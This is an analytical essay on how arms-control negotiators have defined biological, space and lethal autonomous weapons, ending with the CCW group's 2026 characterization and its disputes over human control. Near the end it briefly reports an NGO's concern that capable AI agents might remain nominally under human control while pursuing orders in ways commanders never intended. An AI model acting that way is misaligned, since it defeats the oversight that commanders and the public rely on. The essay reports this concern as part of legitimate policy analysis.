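Thresholds are attractive because an inspector can measure a quantity without having to judge a state's intentions. The cluster munition treaty relies on this kind of test. Thresholds work less well for biological agents, because a few kilograms could sicken or kill thousands of people and a state can grow a large stock from a starter culture within days. If the threshold for some germ were 100 grams, a government could keep 99 grams for military use at each of ten sites and be presumed innocent at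 all of them, while a vaccine maker with 200 grams came under suspicion. Ward, who was not a neutral observer, believed that Russia wanted such "safe harbors" to protect an illegal programme, but the loophole would exist whatever Russia's motives were.

Negotiators had a model for combining the two approaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals by purpose, then lists particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. A chemical missing from the lists is still illegal as a weapon. The Ad Hoc Group was drawing up a similar list of germs for declarations, but Russia wanted the list to set the limits of the ban. In 1999 the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Proposals for Further Consideration by the Chairman and Friends of the Chair* still had the headings for lists, equipment and thresholds in square brackets, along with a rival definition of a biological weapon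 as one "specifically designed" to cause disease or death.

The group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text in March 2001. For the definition of a biological weapon he simply repeated Article I, and Russia complained. Other governments had quite different complaints:

| Issue | Objection to the chairman's text |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Russia wanted criteria that would settle alleged ambiguities in the convention |
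| Export controls | Iran would accept no protocol without new rules on technology transfers; eight other states joined its call for binding ones |
| Suspicious outbreaks of disease | Russia and China wanted no power to investigate them |
| Investigations of suspected cheating | Pakistan wanted a right to refuse on national security grounds |

The dispute over outbreaks dated from 1979, when anthrax killed people near a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had done offensive weapons work there, yet Russia's delegates to the Ad Hoc Group returned to blaming tainted meat. An exact definition of a weapon would not have made them more willing to let investigators in.

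On 25 July 2001 the US withdrew its support, arguing that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. This ended the talks. Ward maintains that they would have failed anyway. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001), written at the time, is more positive and describes the spring session closing with applause and some sense of accomplishment. Most of the states involved seem to have thought Tóth's text good enough. Nobody can know whether Russia and Iran would have held out to the end if the US had stayed.

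Definitions were therefore one of several causes of the deadlock, and not the immediate cause of the collapse. The US was content with the open wording of Article I. Its officials disagreed about whether inspections modelled on those for chemical weapons could work for biology, where nearly all the equipment also has civilian uses and a dangerous laboratory may fit in one room. Inspectors have little to measure under the purpose test. Russia's thresholds would have given them something, but it had little to do with whether a state was making weapons.

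### Why "space weapon" resists definition

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons. A committee of the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, discussed this gap from 1985 to 1994. *The History of PAROS* (Reitmann, 2025), a survey of efforts to prevent an arms race in outer space, reports that the committee's members argued over what a space weapon was and how to verify a ban, and by the end could not even agree that an arms race was coming.

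Space weapons are hard to define partly for physical reasons. Two satellites in low orbit that cross at right angles meet at more than 10 kilometres per second. At that speed each kilogram carries over ten times the energy released by a kilogram of TNT, so a satellite with enough fuel and guidance to hit another can destroy it without a warhead. A craft with a robotic arm for removing debris could also disable a working satellite, and an ordinary radio antenna can jam a neighbour's signals.

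A definition broad enough to cover all of these would ban much of the civilian space industry, while a narrow one would miss many ways of attacking a satellite. New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* argues that any definition will have at least one of these problems.

Russia and China submitted a draft treaty in 2008 and a revised one in 2014. Both would ban placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against space objects. According to the Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons*, the first draft defined a weapon as a device "specially produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects. The 2014 text dropped "specially", much as the landmine negotiators had dropped "primarily", but still defined a weapon by what it was built or converted to do. A weather satellite would not count as a weapon even if its operator later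 rammed something with it. The ban on force would cover the collision, but only after the damage had occurred.

*Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) lists the US's reasons for calling the draft "fundamentally flawed". The draft did not define a space weapon comprehensively, address every kind of threat to satellites, or include a robust means of verification. The most obvious omission was ground-launched missiles. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in January 2007, a year before it submitted the first draft. Russia and China replied that the ban on force would cover a ground-launched attack, but the ban would not stop them from building and testing the missiles. They left verification to a possible later protocol, and the US did not want to sign before verification was settled.

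These criticisms were sound but do not fully explain the US position. Between 2008 and 2015 the European Union promoted a voluntary code of conduct for space that did not require defining a weapon. The Obama administration declined to sign it in 2012, after senators objected to any restriction on US military capabilities in space. China and Russia also opposed the code, partly because the EU had drawn it up outside the UN. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence system, later called Golden Dome, that includes interceptors in orbit. Reitmann gives space-based interceptors, which Russia and China have wanted to ban for decades, as an example of something that states could confidently identify as a weapon.

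### From objects to behaviour

In 2020 Britain led a UN resolution that asked governments which actions in space they considered responsible and which they considered threatening. This approach avoided the old argument over which satellites were weapons. It also covered jamming and other interference that a ban on weapons might miss. Peace Magazine's *No to Weapons in Space* had proposed a similar approach, arguing that a pledge not to deliberately damage space assets would not need a precise definition of a space weapon.

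"Responsible behaviour" is a vague term too. A UN working group discussed it in 2022 and 2023, and several governments worried that powerful states would define it to suit themselves. Russia rejected both the phrase and the idea, and the group ended without a consensus report. Others complained that rules on behaviour would legitimise weapons in space as long as their owners behaved responsibly.

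The most concrete result came from a much narrower rule. In April 2022 the US promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and smash a satellite. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Many countries can detect a launch, and a destroyed satellite leaves wreckage that they can track for years. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from weapons tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

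Canada made the same promise in May 2022. The Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) records that 37 states had made it by October 2023, but Reitmann counted only 38 by mid-2025. Far more governments endorsed the idea than made the promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to encourage such commitments. SpaceNews (2023) reported that China and Russia voted against and India abstained. Those three and the US are the only countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, so most of the states that made the promise gave up something they had never done. Critics have called it an easy promise for the US as well, since it last carried out such a test in 2008 and already knows that its missiles work.

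The table compares the pledge with the Russian-Chinese draft.

| Action | 2014 draft treaty | Test pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a missile interceptor in orbit | Banned | Not covered |
| Launching a debris-removal craft with a robotic arm | Depends on what its maker built it to do | Not covered |
| Ramming another state's satellite | Banned as a use of force | Not covered |
| Destroying one's own satellite with a ground-launched missile, as a test | Disputed | Banned |
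| Firing the same missile and missing on purpose | Not covered | Not covered |

The pledge bans only one of the five actions, but outsiders can tell whether a state has done it without knowing why anyone built the missile. Under the BWC, which covers every conceivable biological weapon, an accuser must often prove what a laboratory was for. Governments could adopt the pledge immediately and individually because it needed neither a definition of a weapon nor Russia's consent. Because the rule is so narrow, a state can keep it and still develop other ways of attacking satellites.

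Events in 2026 exposed that limit. In September the US disclosed that it had weapons in orbit. In October China tested one of its own, apparently without leaving dangerous debris (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*). A satellite fired an interceptor, reportedly at a missile launched from Earth, though it is unclear whether the missile was the target or a distraction. *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) quotes Admiral Sam Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, calling it the first use of a weapon from space. Even if China had made the pledge, the test would have been allowed, because the interceptor was fired from orbit. The treaty China itself had proposed would probably have banned the weapon.

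## Autonomous weapons, 2013–2023: a campaign without an agreed definition

Several veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns next campaigned against weapons that they said did not yet exist. In October 2012 seven non-governmental organisations (NGOs) agreed in New York to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and they launched it in London the following April. Its spokespeople included Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, and Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition. The campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for a treaty against weapons "able to select and attack targets without any human intervention".

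The launch conference drew 33 NGOs from ten countries. By the end of the year the campaign had 48 members in 23 countries, and by August 2020 it had more than 160 in 65 countries, according to *Stopping Killer Robots* (Wareham, 2020), a Human Rights Watch survey of governments' positions.

In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to hold a four-day meeting on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", although any one of them could have blocked it. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*, the French ambassador chairing the session had deliberately drafted a broad mandate. Several governments told him that experts should meet because there was confusion about which weapons were at issue. The lack of a definition evidently did no harm at this stage, but the parties had committed to nothing beyond the meeting.

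### "Meaningful human control"

The campaign's other well-known phrase came from Article 36, a British NGO that Nash directed. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) criticised British policy for being ambiguous. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and had said this could be entirely legal. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. It asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which would require at least three things:

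- The operator and the planners have enough information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects.
- A human takes a positive action to start the attack.
- The people responsible can be held to account for the outcome.

Article 36 wanted a "robust definition" of "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to be the central focus of efforts to ban autonomous weapons. The phrase became vaguer as other people adopted it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that many users had dropped the words "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether a human had to control the attack, the weapon as a whole, or only certain functions.

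UNIDIR nevertheless thought that a precise definition was "perhaps not necessary". The laws of war already forbid "unnecessary suffering" without defining it, and the new phrase, "meaningful human control", gave diplomats without technical training a way to join the discussion. Writing for Article 36, Moyes (2016) conceded in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that any adjective before "human control" would be ambiguous. He preferred "meaningful" because it was general, whereas "appropriate" depended on the context.

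In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seemed to settle a problem while leaving it open. They also doubted that strict versions of the concept would fit ordinary warfare. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers, and leaves the missile's guidance to another computer, yet they counted this as meaningful control.

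The law professor Rebecca Crootof gave the fullest defence of the open wording in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She described three governments that could all support meaningful human control. One requires a human to approve each action, another wants a human who can veto the weapon's actions, and a third thinks that programming the weapon is control enough. She argued that this vagueness may be a strength, because states often accept an imprecise principle first and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life.

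One of Crootof's own examples shows the drawback of this approach. International law already bans weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". Campaigners said this ban covered anti-personnel mines, but the US answered that it did not cover mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. The general rule never settled the dispute, so the campaigners had to win a separate treaty with its own definition.

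Crootof also wanted to limit how strictly anyone could read the phrase. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts in the campaign, had proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre observed that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. Crootof feared that the rule would outlaw guided missiles when they put fewer civilians at risk than a piloted bomber would.

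The phrase spread despite these disputes. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, counts at least nine states that referred to human control at the CCW's 2014 meeting and at least 27 in 2015. The memorandum also acknowledges that states would have to agree on a definition for the phrase to be a useful standard.

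A government's statements about human control were a poor guide to what it would support. By August 2020, 97 countries had stated views on these weapons, and Human Rights Watch listed 30 that had called for a ban. Only eight of the 27 states from 2015 were among them. The Czech Republic, for example, had said that the decision to end a life must remain under meaningful human control, but it did not support a treaty. Two of the others, France and Israel, explicitly rejected negotiating new law in April 2018, as did Russia, Britain and the US, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). Some of the 27 had only expressed interest in the concept, so they broke no promise by not calling for a ban.

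The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (April 2026) reported that people still disagreed widely about what the phrase meant. Some took it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others thought an engineer could exercise control by writing the targeting code years before the weapon was used.

### Four definitions and the weapons they cover

Governments also disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In November 2012, before the campaign's launch, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and officials can waive parts of the policy. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is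 a Killer Robot?*, calls the directive's definition the most common one and a starting point for many others, including the campaign's.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, used a similar test. In 2015 it described autonomous weapons as those that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and by 2021 it had changed "attack" to "apply force to". It acknowledged that some weapons already in use met this description.

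Britain's 2011 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for a machine "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". A commander could presumably tell such a machine to protect a convoy and leave it to work out what that involved. In 2018 China listed five traits of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. It carries a lethal payload.
2. No human intervenes during the entire task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
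4. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what humans expect.

The table applies the four definitions to some existing weapons. Phalanx is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The Super aEgis II is a South Korean sentry gun. Harpy is an Israeli drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. SMArt 155 is the German artillery shell that is exempt from the cluster munition ban because its submunitions seek out individual targets.

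| Weapon | US | Red Cross | Britain, 2011 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper drone, with a remote crew | No | No | No | No |
| SMArt 155 shell | Disputable | Yes | No | No |
| Phalanx, in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Super aEgis II, if set to fire by itself | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The US entry for SMArt 155 is uncertain because, as the scholar Heather Roff complained, "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation. A gun crew that fires the shell at a column of tanks has in one sense selected the target, but the submunitions pick which tanks to hit. This ability to pick targets, which made the weapon acceptable in 2008, makes it a possible autonomous weapon under the later definitions.

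No weapon in the table meets the British test, and perhaps none ever will. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) points out that such a demanding test let Britain say it had no plans to acquire autonomous weapons while accepting no limit on what it built. The unmanned aircraft in the 2011 note, which would fire based on its own sensors without human approval, would fall outside the definition because it would not need to understand anyone's intent.

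The ministry defended itself by saying that people use the word in different ways. Its 2018 concept note said that engineers may call even a simple mechanical device autonomous, while in ethics and law the word implies agency, which no machine possesses. This account of the word is reasonable but doesn't help much in deciding which weapons to limit. A House of Lords committee had already urged the government to adopt a definition like the rest of the world's, and ministers refused. Britain's 2022 policy focused instead on the human's role. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reported that the policy called systems that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable. The policy left open what "context-appropriate" meant.

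China's list excludes even more weapons, because it requires all five traits. Phalanx doesn't qualify because its operator can override it, and the Super aEgis II doesn't because its makers designed it to tell uniforms apart and give a warning before it fires. A ban on these terms would add almost nothing, because few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, and the fourth trait describes indiscriminate attacks, which existing law already forbids.

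On 13 April 2018 China told the GGE that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development or production. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that on the same day China's air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. China's definition of the weapons to be banned would have excluded every weapon then in service. Its military's own dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" much more broadly, to include any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Campaigners at first welcomed the announcement as a victory, and China is one of the 30 countries on the Human Rights Watch list of supporters.

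The broad definitions create the opposite problem by covering weapons that few people wanted to ban, such as Phalanx, which navies have used for decades with little protest. The campaign spoke of future weapons, but its launch statement described a capability that some existing weapons had.

One possible solution is to define a broad category and ban only part of it. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or that target people, and restricting the rest. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) nominally took a similar approach. It used the five traits to define "unacceptable" weapons and left the definition of the wider category for later. The drafters of such a treaty would still have to agree on its scope, but they would not have to ban every autonomous weapon.

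### Must states define the weapon before they negotiate?

Military lawyers and governments argued for settling the definition first. In 2013 Colonel Alexander Bolt of the Canadian forces said that no obvious definition existed, but that "the definition is key to a meaningful discussion" of legal advice on these weapons. Article 36's *UK government* records that the British government called working definitions of both the weapons and human control "an essential first step" for the 2017 talks. In a 2022 paper, China called the definition the key to negotiating any practical control measures. It added that because much of the technology has civilian uses, a wider discussion would produce more disagreement.

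In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, argued that the degree of human involvement cannot by itself define a class of weapons. His example was the C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Under US policy, it can count as semi-autonomous, human-supervised or autonomous, depending on how soldiers use it. Cox proposed also classifying weapons by their purpose, by what autonomy contributes to how they function and by how engineers programmed them.

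Campaigners preferred to start from the human's role. In the April 2018 *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, Wareham (2018) asked states to agree on what counts as acceptable human control and to prohibit weapons that fall short of it. She urged them to submit draft wording before the next meeting, so that they would work out the standard while writing the rules. That August, Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions of selecting and attacking targets.

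Some scholars thought the demand for a definition was tactical. An article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva said that insisting on one before negotiations "looks like an attempt to inject uncertainty" to delay any agreement. It also said that some governments had defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that they were in effect declaring them non-existent. Such a government can call for a definition, offer one that nobody else will accept, and then cite the lack of agreement as proof that negotiations would be premature.

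On launch day the roboticist Noel Sharkey insisted that killer robots were not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots", but the campaign's label suggested they were, which helped governments that preferred to treat the problem as distant. Campaigners later pointed to weapons already in service, and to a UN report suggesting that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone might have attacked people autonomously in Libya. It remains uncertain whether the drone was operating by itself.

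The lawyers' evidence shows that a treaty needs a workable definition by the time soldiers have to obey it, but not that diplomats need one before they start negotiating. The landmine and cluster munition negotiators settled their definitions only at the final conference of each process. Those precedents are weaker than campaigners would like, because no single state had a veto in either negotiation.

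The charge of delay is hard to prove, because a state can ask for a definition either sincerely or to obstruct. The Red Cross, which had no weapons programme to protect, also urged states to agree on what makes human control adequate. But the main opponents' positions suggest that the lack of a definition was not holding them back. The US had had a usable definition since 2012, yet in August 2019 it joined Russia in calling treaty negotiations "premature". Cox himself argued that the US and its allies had a strategic interest in resisting any process outside the CCW, which would be true however well anyone defined the weapons. And when the GGE agreed on a description in 2026, the CCW's parties still could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

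### What ten years of talks produced

The GGE gradually stopped trying to define the weapons. Its 2018 agenda included a "characterization of the systems under consideration" (United Nations, 2018), and that April delegations discussed four broad approaches to characterizing them. In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, affirming that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

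Diplomats wrote "human-machine interaction" into the principles instead of "meaningful human control", and allowed it to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. A government that considers careful programming sufficient could accept this wording as easily as one that wants a human to approve every shot. Human Rights Watch dismissed the principles as no more than a guide for the group's own deliberations. A review conference in December 2021 produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty, although a majority of the CCW's parties wanted a binding instrument.

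In May 2023 the GGE adopted a somewhat more specific report. It stated that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is incapable of complying with the laws of war. It added that states should, where necessary, limit the targets such a weapon can engage, and how long and over what area it operates. A commander can check those limits, but the ban on unlawful weapons repeated existing law. The report applied these provisions to weapons based on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", but the governments that approved it still had not agreed on how to define a lethal autonomous weapon system.

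## Autonomous weapons, 2024–2026: writing a characterization

At their 2023 meeting, the CCW's parties gave the GGE three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration without legal force, so governments could accept the assignment whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one. In 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft that diplomats called the rolling text, and he revised it as delegations commented. It included a description of the weapons, something the group had never agreed on.

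The group spent 30 days in formal meetings over the three years, and delegations were still working on the description on the last day. On 4 September 2026 they adopted it as paragraph 25 of their final report.

### The wording

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), from that December, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator steps in. To engage a target is to attack it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the opening sentence that the group finally adopted. It has four parts:

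- The system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
- It "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target".
- It can do so "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It does so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Three sub-paragraphs follow, and the first, 25A, deals with how much a person may decide in advance. In the draft of 31 August, its first sentence included a system in the description even if somebody had programmed it with "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". Its second sentence excluded a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". 25B included a system even if its users only destroyed objects or injured people with it. 25C let governments modify the description later to include or exclude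 types of system.

### Why "characterize" and not "define"

The word "characterize" let governments accept a description without committing to the scope of a treaty. Pakistan's delegate explained the reasoning on 31 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript that garbles some words. He said the group had sometimes behaved as if every word of the description had to be watertight before it could agree on anything else. He thought no description could be watertight, and that negotiators would refine this one later.

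Other delegations ignored the distinction. Sri Lanka called paragraph 25 a "workable definition". The Red Cross used the same phrase in its paper for the session, ICRC (2026), and urged states not to weaken or narrow the paragraph.

Norway wanted the description to start broad. Its delegate argued that a description creates no obligations, and that negotiators can narrow a category more easily than they can widen it once they have seen the rules. The cluster munition negotiators also started broad, but a government that wanted an exception had to persuade the others, whereas in the CCW a government can withhold its consent until it gets one.

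China's delegate warned that a narrow description would leave loopholes, while a broad one would include conventional weapons that armies have used for years and that other law already covers.

### "Identify", and the question of death

A system now fits the description only if it identifies, selects and engages targets. Norway's delegate called this a big concession, because an earlier version had made identification an alternative to the other functions. The 2012 US definition requires only selecting and engaging. Suppose a soldier marks every tank in a valley and a machine picks which of them to hit. That machine selects and engages targets but arguably does not identify them, so the new description might not cover it.

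South Africa wanted to go further and write "positively identify", to add certainty and reliability. Norway objected that the description would then exclude weapons that cannot identify their targets reliably, even though these are more worrying. The group left "positively" out.

Delegations disagreed more sharply about whether the definition should require lethality. The December draft mentioned it only in the name of the weapons and in sub-paragraph B. The US, India and Israel wanted to add "with lethal force" to the opening sentence, and Russia wanted "causing death to a person". Russia argued that the group's mandate covered lethal systems, so weapons that only damaged infrastructure fell outside it. France and Austria replied that the laws of war have no category of "lethal" weapons. Norway pointed out that, under Russia's wording, nobody could tell whether a weapon met the definition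 until somebody had fired it and seen whether it killed anyone.

The final text mentions loss of life in its opening sentence, so the US, Russia and their allies on this point got much of what they wanted. But In den Bosch limited the effect of that mention before the group adopted the text. In the United Nations transcript for 4 September, he recorded the understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, "including the manner of engagement". The text therefore covers a drone that can kill, even when it hits an empty truck, but not a machine that can only jam radios. The opening sentence still does not define "lethal".

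### Capability instead of purpose

China also wanted to limit the description to systems "designed" to kill people. Israel supported "designed to" because CCW protocols already use such language and because, in its view, a weapon's intended use is crucial to reviewing it. India also preferred the phrase, though it said this was not a red line. It distinguished "designed to" from "primarily designed to", the wording in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons.

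Switzerland answered that a design test would shift attention from what a system can do to what its maker says it is for. Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove". Its delegate added that engineers build most weapons to produce some physical effect, not specifically to kill people, so the test would limit the category to anti-personnel systems. In den Bosch was also unenthusiastic, saying the phrase came from another protocol, which was "not the protocol that is above my bed at home".

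On the last day he stated for the record that the description does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. He added that the group had considered proposals to include such criteria but had not adopted them. An arms maker therefore cannot exclude a product from the category by claiming it has a different main use, as campaigners had feared governments would do with mines in 1996.

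The capability test makes the category very broad, and a late change to the opening sentence may have made it broader. The June draft referred to "functionally integrated" components. The US objected to the phrase, and Israel feared it would cover outside equipment that only supplies a weapon with information. The group replaced it with "operating together", which In den Bosch said meant the same thing.

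EJIL: Talk! disputes this with the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not count as functionally integrated with it, but the two may well count as operating together. In a network of drones, one may spot a target, another confirm it and a third fire, and they may swap roles as circumstances change, so nobody can say in advance which machines make up the weapon. Governments that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, and might have to extend those reviews to sensors and software. The phrase Israel and the US accepted may therefore be looser than the one they considered too loose.

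### When has a person chosen the target?

Much of paragraph 25's practical effect depends on the two sentences of 25A, and Pakistan's delegate showed how the second could undo the first. Soldiers usually identify a group of targets, such as all the tanks in a district, by its characteristics. If such a group counts as a "specific group of targets", the description excludes a weapon that hunts for tanks by itself, even though the talks were meant to address such weapons.

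The Red Cross proposed the phrase "group of specific targets" so that people would have to choose each target, even within a group. Norway, Austria, Switzerland and Brazil preferred this word order. In den Bosch had deliberately chosen "specific group of targets" because he thought the alternative would treat each member as an individual target and make the word "group" redundant.

Norway was willing to leave the relation between the sentences unclear, and its delegate put it in "the category of constructive ambiguity that we can address in our future work". The chair then read out an interpretation that removed much of the ambiguity. He said a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system still fits the description.

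After he finished, Turkey spoke on other matters and nobody contested his reading. But a spoken understanding is easier to dispute than a written rule, because a government could later say that it had agreed only to the text. The landmine negotiators faced the same choice in 1997 and moved the statement by 20 states about anti-handling devices into the treaty itself.

The table shows what became of the main proposals.

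| Proposal | Main supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mention death in the opening sentence | US, Russia, India, Israel | Accepted, but as a capability |
| Replace "functionally integrated" | US, Israel | Accepted |
| Limit the category by design purpose | China, Israel, India | Not adopted |
| Delete the first sentence of 25A | China | Not adopted |
| Write "positively identify" | South Africa | Not adopted |
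| Write "group of specific targets" | Red Cross, Norway, Austria, Switzerland, Brazil | Old wording kept, with a spoken explanation |

### Four systems

The results below follow from the opening sentence, the two sentences of 25A and the chair's explanation of them.

| System | Who determines the specific target? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition told to attack any air-defence radar in an area | The system | Yes |
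| Missile that a pilot has locked onto one aircraft | The pilot | No |
| Ship's air-defence gun in automatic mode | Usually the gun | Probably |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | The officer | No, by itself |

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. If its operator has named only a class of targets, such as radars, the munition identifies and selects a particular one and dives at it. It still falls under the characterization, because the operator specified only "a set of potential targets". It also does so if the radar is unmanned, because the munition could kill a crew.

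A "fire-and-forget" missile steers itself to a specific target that a person has determined. Delegations wanted to keep such weapons out of the characterization because armies have used them for decades with little controversy. Brazil noticed that an exception for these missiles could also cover a munition that is sent after one chosen vehicle and then searches for hours or days. A school bus may have parked beside the vehicle by the time the munition finds it. Brazil therefore proposed that the operator should also have to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland supported the idea and Norway thought it promising, but the chair's closing explanation of the paragraph did not include this condition.

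The air-defence gun is harder to classify. In automatic mode it identifies incoming missiles, selects them and fires. Destroying a missile kills nobody, but the test is what a system can do, and the gun could also hit a crewed aircraft. Its crew might argue that they switched it on against one salvo they had seen on radar, and that the salvo was a specific group of targets. That argument is plausible, but it fails if the crew leave the gun running all night against whatever appears.

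Norway's delegate said that some governments wanted to avoid covering these guns as far as possible. He saw no harm in covering them, because they raise few concerns about human control and negotiators could leave them unrestricted. Sub-paragraph C also allows governments to exclude them by name later.

Software that only recommends targets does not engage them, and SIPRI concluded that an earlier rolling text would not cover AI decision-support systems, which Israel has reportedly used to inform its targeting in Gaza. An officer who approves a hundred recommendations in an hour may exercise little judgement, yet that approval keeps the system outside the characterization. If the army removes the officer and sends the software's output straight to a weapon, the same program becomes one of the "technological components operating together".

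### The second open term

A government can more easily accept a broad description of a weapon if it is free to decide what the rules on that weapon require. The central requirement in the December 2025 draft was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the draft listed measures that would provide it. Users were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system was not to make significant changes to its own mission. Somebody had to be able to deactivate it in time, or it had to be able to destroy or disable itself.

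A commander can act on such a list, but "context-appropriate" lets each government decide how much control a situation calls for. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) named human control and the definition of the weapons as the main disagreements, and thought the group might well fail to reach consensus.

By the last session the wording under discussion was "control and human judgment". Britain liked this order, arguing that states place systems under control, whereas only people exercise judgment. The African states argued that judgment must come first and inform control. Cuba still wanted "meaningful human control", applied at every stage, including target selection and attack. Turkey asked the chair to restore a sentence explaining that human control does not imply constant direct control. The programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office,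 included a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

Suppose an officer orders a drone to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds in a ten-kilometre square during the next two hours. Turkey could regard the order and its limits as sufficient human control, but Cuba could not, because the drone alone selects and attacks each vehicle. Both could still sign a text that requires "control and human judgment".

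INHR, a non-governmental organisation that spoke at the session, raised the separate concern that more capable AI agents might stay nominally under human control while pursuing an order in ways the commander never intended. An off switch is of limited use to someone who does not understand what the system is doing.

On 3 September, In den Bosch sent the paragraphs on human control to an informal evening meeting, according to another machine-generated United Nations transcript. The final report requires control and human judgement to ensure that states comply with the law, and sets out how people exercise them. Turkey said before the adoption that these words created no new legal standard. A few days later, Russia told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of control for themselves, according to the United Nations transcript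 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### What consensus cost

To get a report that nobody would block, In den Bosch also deleted a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have, so he removed the whole paragraph and left the subject to any future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of the paragraph, which would have applied to arms manufacturers and exporters as well as soldiers.

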